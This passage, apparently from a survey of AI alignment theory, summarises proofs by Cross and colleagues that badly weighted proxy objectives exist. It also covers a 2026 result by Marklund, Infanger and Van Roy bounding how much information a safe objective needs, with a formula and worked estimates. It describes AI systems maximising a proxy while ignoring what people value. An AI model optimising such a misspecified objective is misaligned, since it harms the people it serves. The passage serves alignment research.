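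Cross and colleagues' third model assumes that the system values everything people value but weighs the goods differently. A restaurant's system might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but give meals so much weight that it serves as many as possible and ignores satisfaction. For any point where neither good can increase without reducing the other, some proxy ranks that point highest. These proofs show only that bad proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say that estimating how often training would produce one requires further assumptions, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

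In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a developer must supply to make an objective safe. They assume that the true value of every outcome lies between −1 and 1, so their result holds even when human value is bounded. In their model, a fixed objective scores outcomes, and the agent knows its environment well enough to maximize that score. They also assume that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one gives no information about the value of another.

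Let V be the lowest safe level of expected value, and let v be roughly what an agent would achieve by optimizing a random objective. Let p be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The objective must then contain at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

bits of information about what people value. The factor 1/p arises because a safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

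The size of this requirement depends heavily on p. If V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. If p is one in a trillion, it is about 290 gigabytes. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a developer might need millions or billions of them. That estimate is informal, whereas the theorem is precise. The theorem also assumes independence, which makes the problem harder than it would be if similar outcomes had similar values. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement could still be enormous.

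Marklund and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, even an objective with very little information can improve on an uninformed agent if a penalty weakens optimization by keeping the system close enough to its starting behavior. The penalty in RLHF has the same form, and stopping training early has a similar effect. But both limit how much good a system can do. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system could instead keep updating its objective as people respond to what it does. Their theorem doesn't cover this approach, and they leave open whether it would prevent catastrophe.
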